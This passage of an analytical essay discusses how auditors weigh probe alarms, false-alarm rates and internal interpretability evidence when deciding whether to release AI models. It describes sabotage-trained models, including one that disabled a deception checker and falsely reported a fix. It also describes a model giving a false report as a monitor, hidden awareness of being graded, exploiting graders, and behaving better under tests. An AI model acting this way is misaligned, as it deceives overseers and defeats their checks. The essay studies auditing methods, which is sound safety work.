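probability = 4.5 / (4.5 + 19) ≈ 19%

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are flawed, and the probe flags 45 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 harmless models, so only 45 of the 235 flagged models, or 19%, are flawed. As with labels for rare features, most alarms are false because harmless cases are so much more common.

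If a second test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, it multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. If it doesn't, it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, the share of flawed models that pass divided by the share of harmless models that pass.

| Evidence | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 5% |
| One alarm | 19% |
| Two independent alarms | 52% |
| Three independent alarms | 83% |
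| One alarm, then a second test without one | 3% |

Whether 19% is enough depends on the costs. If acting needlessly costs c, and acting on a real flaw prevents a loss of b, then acting is worthwhile when the probability is above

c / (c + b)

Suppose an unnecessary review does 1 unit of harm and a review that catches a real flaw does 99 units of good. The auditor should then order a review if the chance of a flaw is above 1%, which it was even before the alarm. If a needless delay to the release does 1 unit of harm and a justified one does 4 units of good, the threshold for delaying is 20%. The chance of a flaw is just below that after one alarm, and a second independent alarm would raise it enough to justify the delay. These values are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but whether an unexplained signal is enough to act on clearly depends on the decision.

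The second test adds this much only if it is independent of the first, meaning the two don't tend to be wrong about the same models. Suppose the second probe learned from the same examples as the first. Of the models the first had flagged, it might also flag 95% of the flawed ones and 80% of the harmless ones. The odds that a model flagged by both is flawed would then be only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, times higher than after the first test, and the probability would rise from 19% to 22%. The two probes that gave Cedar high scores at different layers probably shared errors like this. Cedar's improvement after training was better corroboration because it came from a different kind of test.

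Knowing why a signal is active helps here, even if the auditor never labels it. For example, two probes might both respond to the same harmless trigger, such as an odd turn of phrase. An auditor who knew what triggers each probe could see this at once, instead of having to discover it from the probes' mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose the test in advance. An auditor who tries ten independent signals, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, and reports whichever ones raise an alarm will find at least one on a harmless model with a probability of

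1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) addresses this problem with decoys, as Enkhbayar did for SAE features. It searches for properties of test questions that are associated with a model's errors, using a threshold meant to keep chance findings to an estimated 10%. It then retests the properties that pass, using questions held back from the search. Neither method requires an explanation of its findings.

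The false-alarm rate is the hardest figure to obtain. Lowering it from 20% to 1% would raise the probability after one alarm from 19% to 83%, the same level that three independent alarms from the weaker probe would give. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 harmless models without an alarm, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The sandbagging game had three harmless models in its final round. Testing many transcripts from one harmless model is easier, but it won't reveal alarms caused by the quirks of other models.

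### What caught the saboteurs

A test that Anthropic published in January 2026 comes closer to a real release audit. Treutlein and colleagues gave an auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor was Sam Bowman, a researcher with a similar role in the company's real audits. Within two hours, Bowman had identified all three models trained to sabotage and cleared the two harmless ones.

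The evidence came from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's version of the Petri testing program ran about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, with scores and a written report. Bowman then read transcripts with high scores. One showed misbehaviour that could be seen without reading the model's activations. An engineer had asked the model to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so it could no longer detect anything, and said it had fixed the problem.

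Bowman put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97%, and "would try hard to block broad deployment". For the harmless models, Bowman put the chance below 50%. Both of these models showed more general misbehaviour than Anthropic's released models, and one had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no further clear sabotage.

On its own, the automated program identified only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly scored and summarised nearly all the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but the overall report left those transcripts out. They also barely changed the average scores, because thousands of other transcripts contained so much miscellaneous misbehaviour. Average feature strengths could hide a rare signal in the same way, so an auditor who monitors an unnamed feature should look at its highest values as well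 as its mean.

One of the most useful scores was for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", which doesn't identify any particular flaw. Sorting transcripts by this score led Bowman to many of the incriminating examples. The vague signal was enough to decide which transcripts to read, and those transcripts then provided the case for blocking a release.

Clearing two harmless models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a method that wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs were also overt. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would be incriminating and an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. A model that recognised the audit might also behave well until it was over. The test didn't include either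 of these cases, where internal signals would be most valuable.

### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards use internal evidence alongside tests of behaviour. For example, the white-box investigations in the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included sections on comparing the model's internals at different points in training and on inhibiting its internal representations of being tested.

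The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a larger-scale use of SAE features. *Section 4b*, from an outside summary of the card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and checked features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that the SAE covered a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to select features that mattered to the output. The selected features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

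Anthropic also used steering as an experiment. It looked in the model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppressed that representation to see whether the model's behaviour changed (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*). This experiment gives better evidence than the feature's activity alone, although suppressing one representation can also weaken others, such as those behind refusals.

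According to a summary by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. In 6%, the model was actively exploiting the situation. Reading transcripts would have missed this because the model almost never mentioned the grader in writing. The awareness apparently affected how the model presented its work and not the code itself, so a developer could reasonably examine those environments without holding back the model.

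By November, Anthropic was scoring internal evidence across the whole behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' output connects awareness of a test to something specific the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

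cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. That is a serious omission for anyone deciding about a release. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the 43% hardly matters. If it behaves much better during tests, the rest of the audit makes it look safer than it is.

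A simple behavioural experiment gives part of the answer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one sentence to a task on which models tend to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task with an unusually obvious hint. Still, the experiment measures the effect that cheema wanted to know about, and it didn't require access to the model's internals.

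In each of these uses, somebody had chosen the concept in advance, whether deception, distress or awareness of a test, so none of them is an example of acting on a signal that nobody can describe. Anthropic mostly used the internal evidence to decide where to look or how far to trust its other tests. Similarly, when the team traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to half-translated training data, it confirmed what the NLA suggested by searching the data.

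It is harder to tell how much any of this affects the final judgement about risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the company's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these cards, thinks most of the company's risk decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low. But he describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by overall impression, and he asks what result would have crossed a threshold. An auditor who wants an internal signal to affect a release should answer that question before measuring the signal.

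### Who has to understand the evidence

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes that the people who understand the evidence should be experts in the subject the model is working on. In one of his examples, an AI system attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency. The system's explanation shows that it relied on how common the deficiency is at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for the patient's group and asks for a correction. A note that neuron 4567 was active would not have helped the doctor.

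Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice mistakes. By this standard, even a clear explanation fails if it persuades someone to accept a wrong answer. He contrasts this with how developers evaluate systems such as activation oracles, where they measure how accurately the system answers questions. A system could do well on that measure and still not help anyone catch an error.

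The standard is a good one, and few of the tools in auditing games have been tested against it. But Barez presents a research agenda, not results. Another of his examples shows how much depends on the expert. A patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight, and the system suggests a lung infection. In the example, the explanation shows that the system ignored the flight, and the proper correction is to give more weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency, so a permanent edit in favour of jet lag could make the system worse. It also isn't clear who the expert would be for a hidden aim that nobody suspects.

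A low error rate is a reason to act on a probe's results, even if no one understands the probe. For example, it might have correctly flagged 95 of the last 100 flawed models and wrongly flagged one of the last 300 harmless ones. Most audits have no comparable record of how often explanations are right. In the sandbagging game, the unexplained probe scores indicated that Cedar was sandbagging, while the readable evidence indicated that it wasn't.

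A signal's track record covers only the kinds of flaw it was tested on. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that lies about its aims with a "fanatic", which has no lie to conceal because it treats its harmful behaviour as right. In two model architectures, probes for deception caught the liar 96–100% of the time but missed the fanatic. Anyone who knew that the probes responded to deception could have predicted this, but with only the hit rate to go on, an auditor might have taken the probes' failure to flag the fanatic as good evidence that it was safe.

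Regulators have the most trouble with such gaps, because some laws and guidelines call for evidence that a flaw is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that many of these presume evidence about hidden aims or loss of control that behavioural tests can't supply, since a model that hides an aim throughout testing produces the same results as a model without one. They consider behavioural tests adequate for other claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability or stays within a limit on bias. Their reading of the documents involves judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

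Their remedy is a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects the relevant requests with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new examples
- an intervention showing that removing certain components lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
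- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the components emerged during safety training

An outside verifier would set these minimums beforehand and repeat the work on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret. It would publish the outcome whether or not the results held up. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for some of the evidence on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models.

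Under this scheme, a regulator could accept the evidence without understanding the direction, provided an independent party had reproduced its effects. This is close to the case for validated signals, and it requires several kinds of evidence instead of an explanation. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection is that a probe can pass every check without having found what makes the model safe. They reply that three lines of evidence are harder to satisfy by accident, or by gaming one of them, than a single line. That is true if the lines are independent, but all three could depend on the same unrepresentative set of prompts.

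The AUROC minimum also calls for caution. It draws on a study in which deception probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. The blue team in the sandbagging game used similar methods but didn't trust its probes, because it couldn't tell from a high score on one set of examples what an alarm on an unfamiliar model meant.

The trial also differs from the problem it is meant to address. The claim about biological weapons concerns something the model does when asked, so a verifier can test it on examples. But there are no such examples for the claim "This model has no hidden aims", and the trial's rules exclude claims that can't be tested this way. Seth and Sankarapu accept that governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove if internal evidence can't be made reproducible. They would also change their minds if trials showed that the three kinds of evidence were no better than well-designed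 behavioural tests at distinguishing an aligned model from one that hides its misalignment well.
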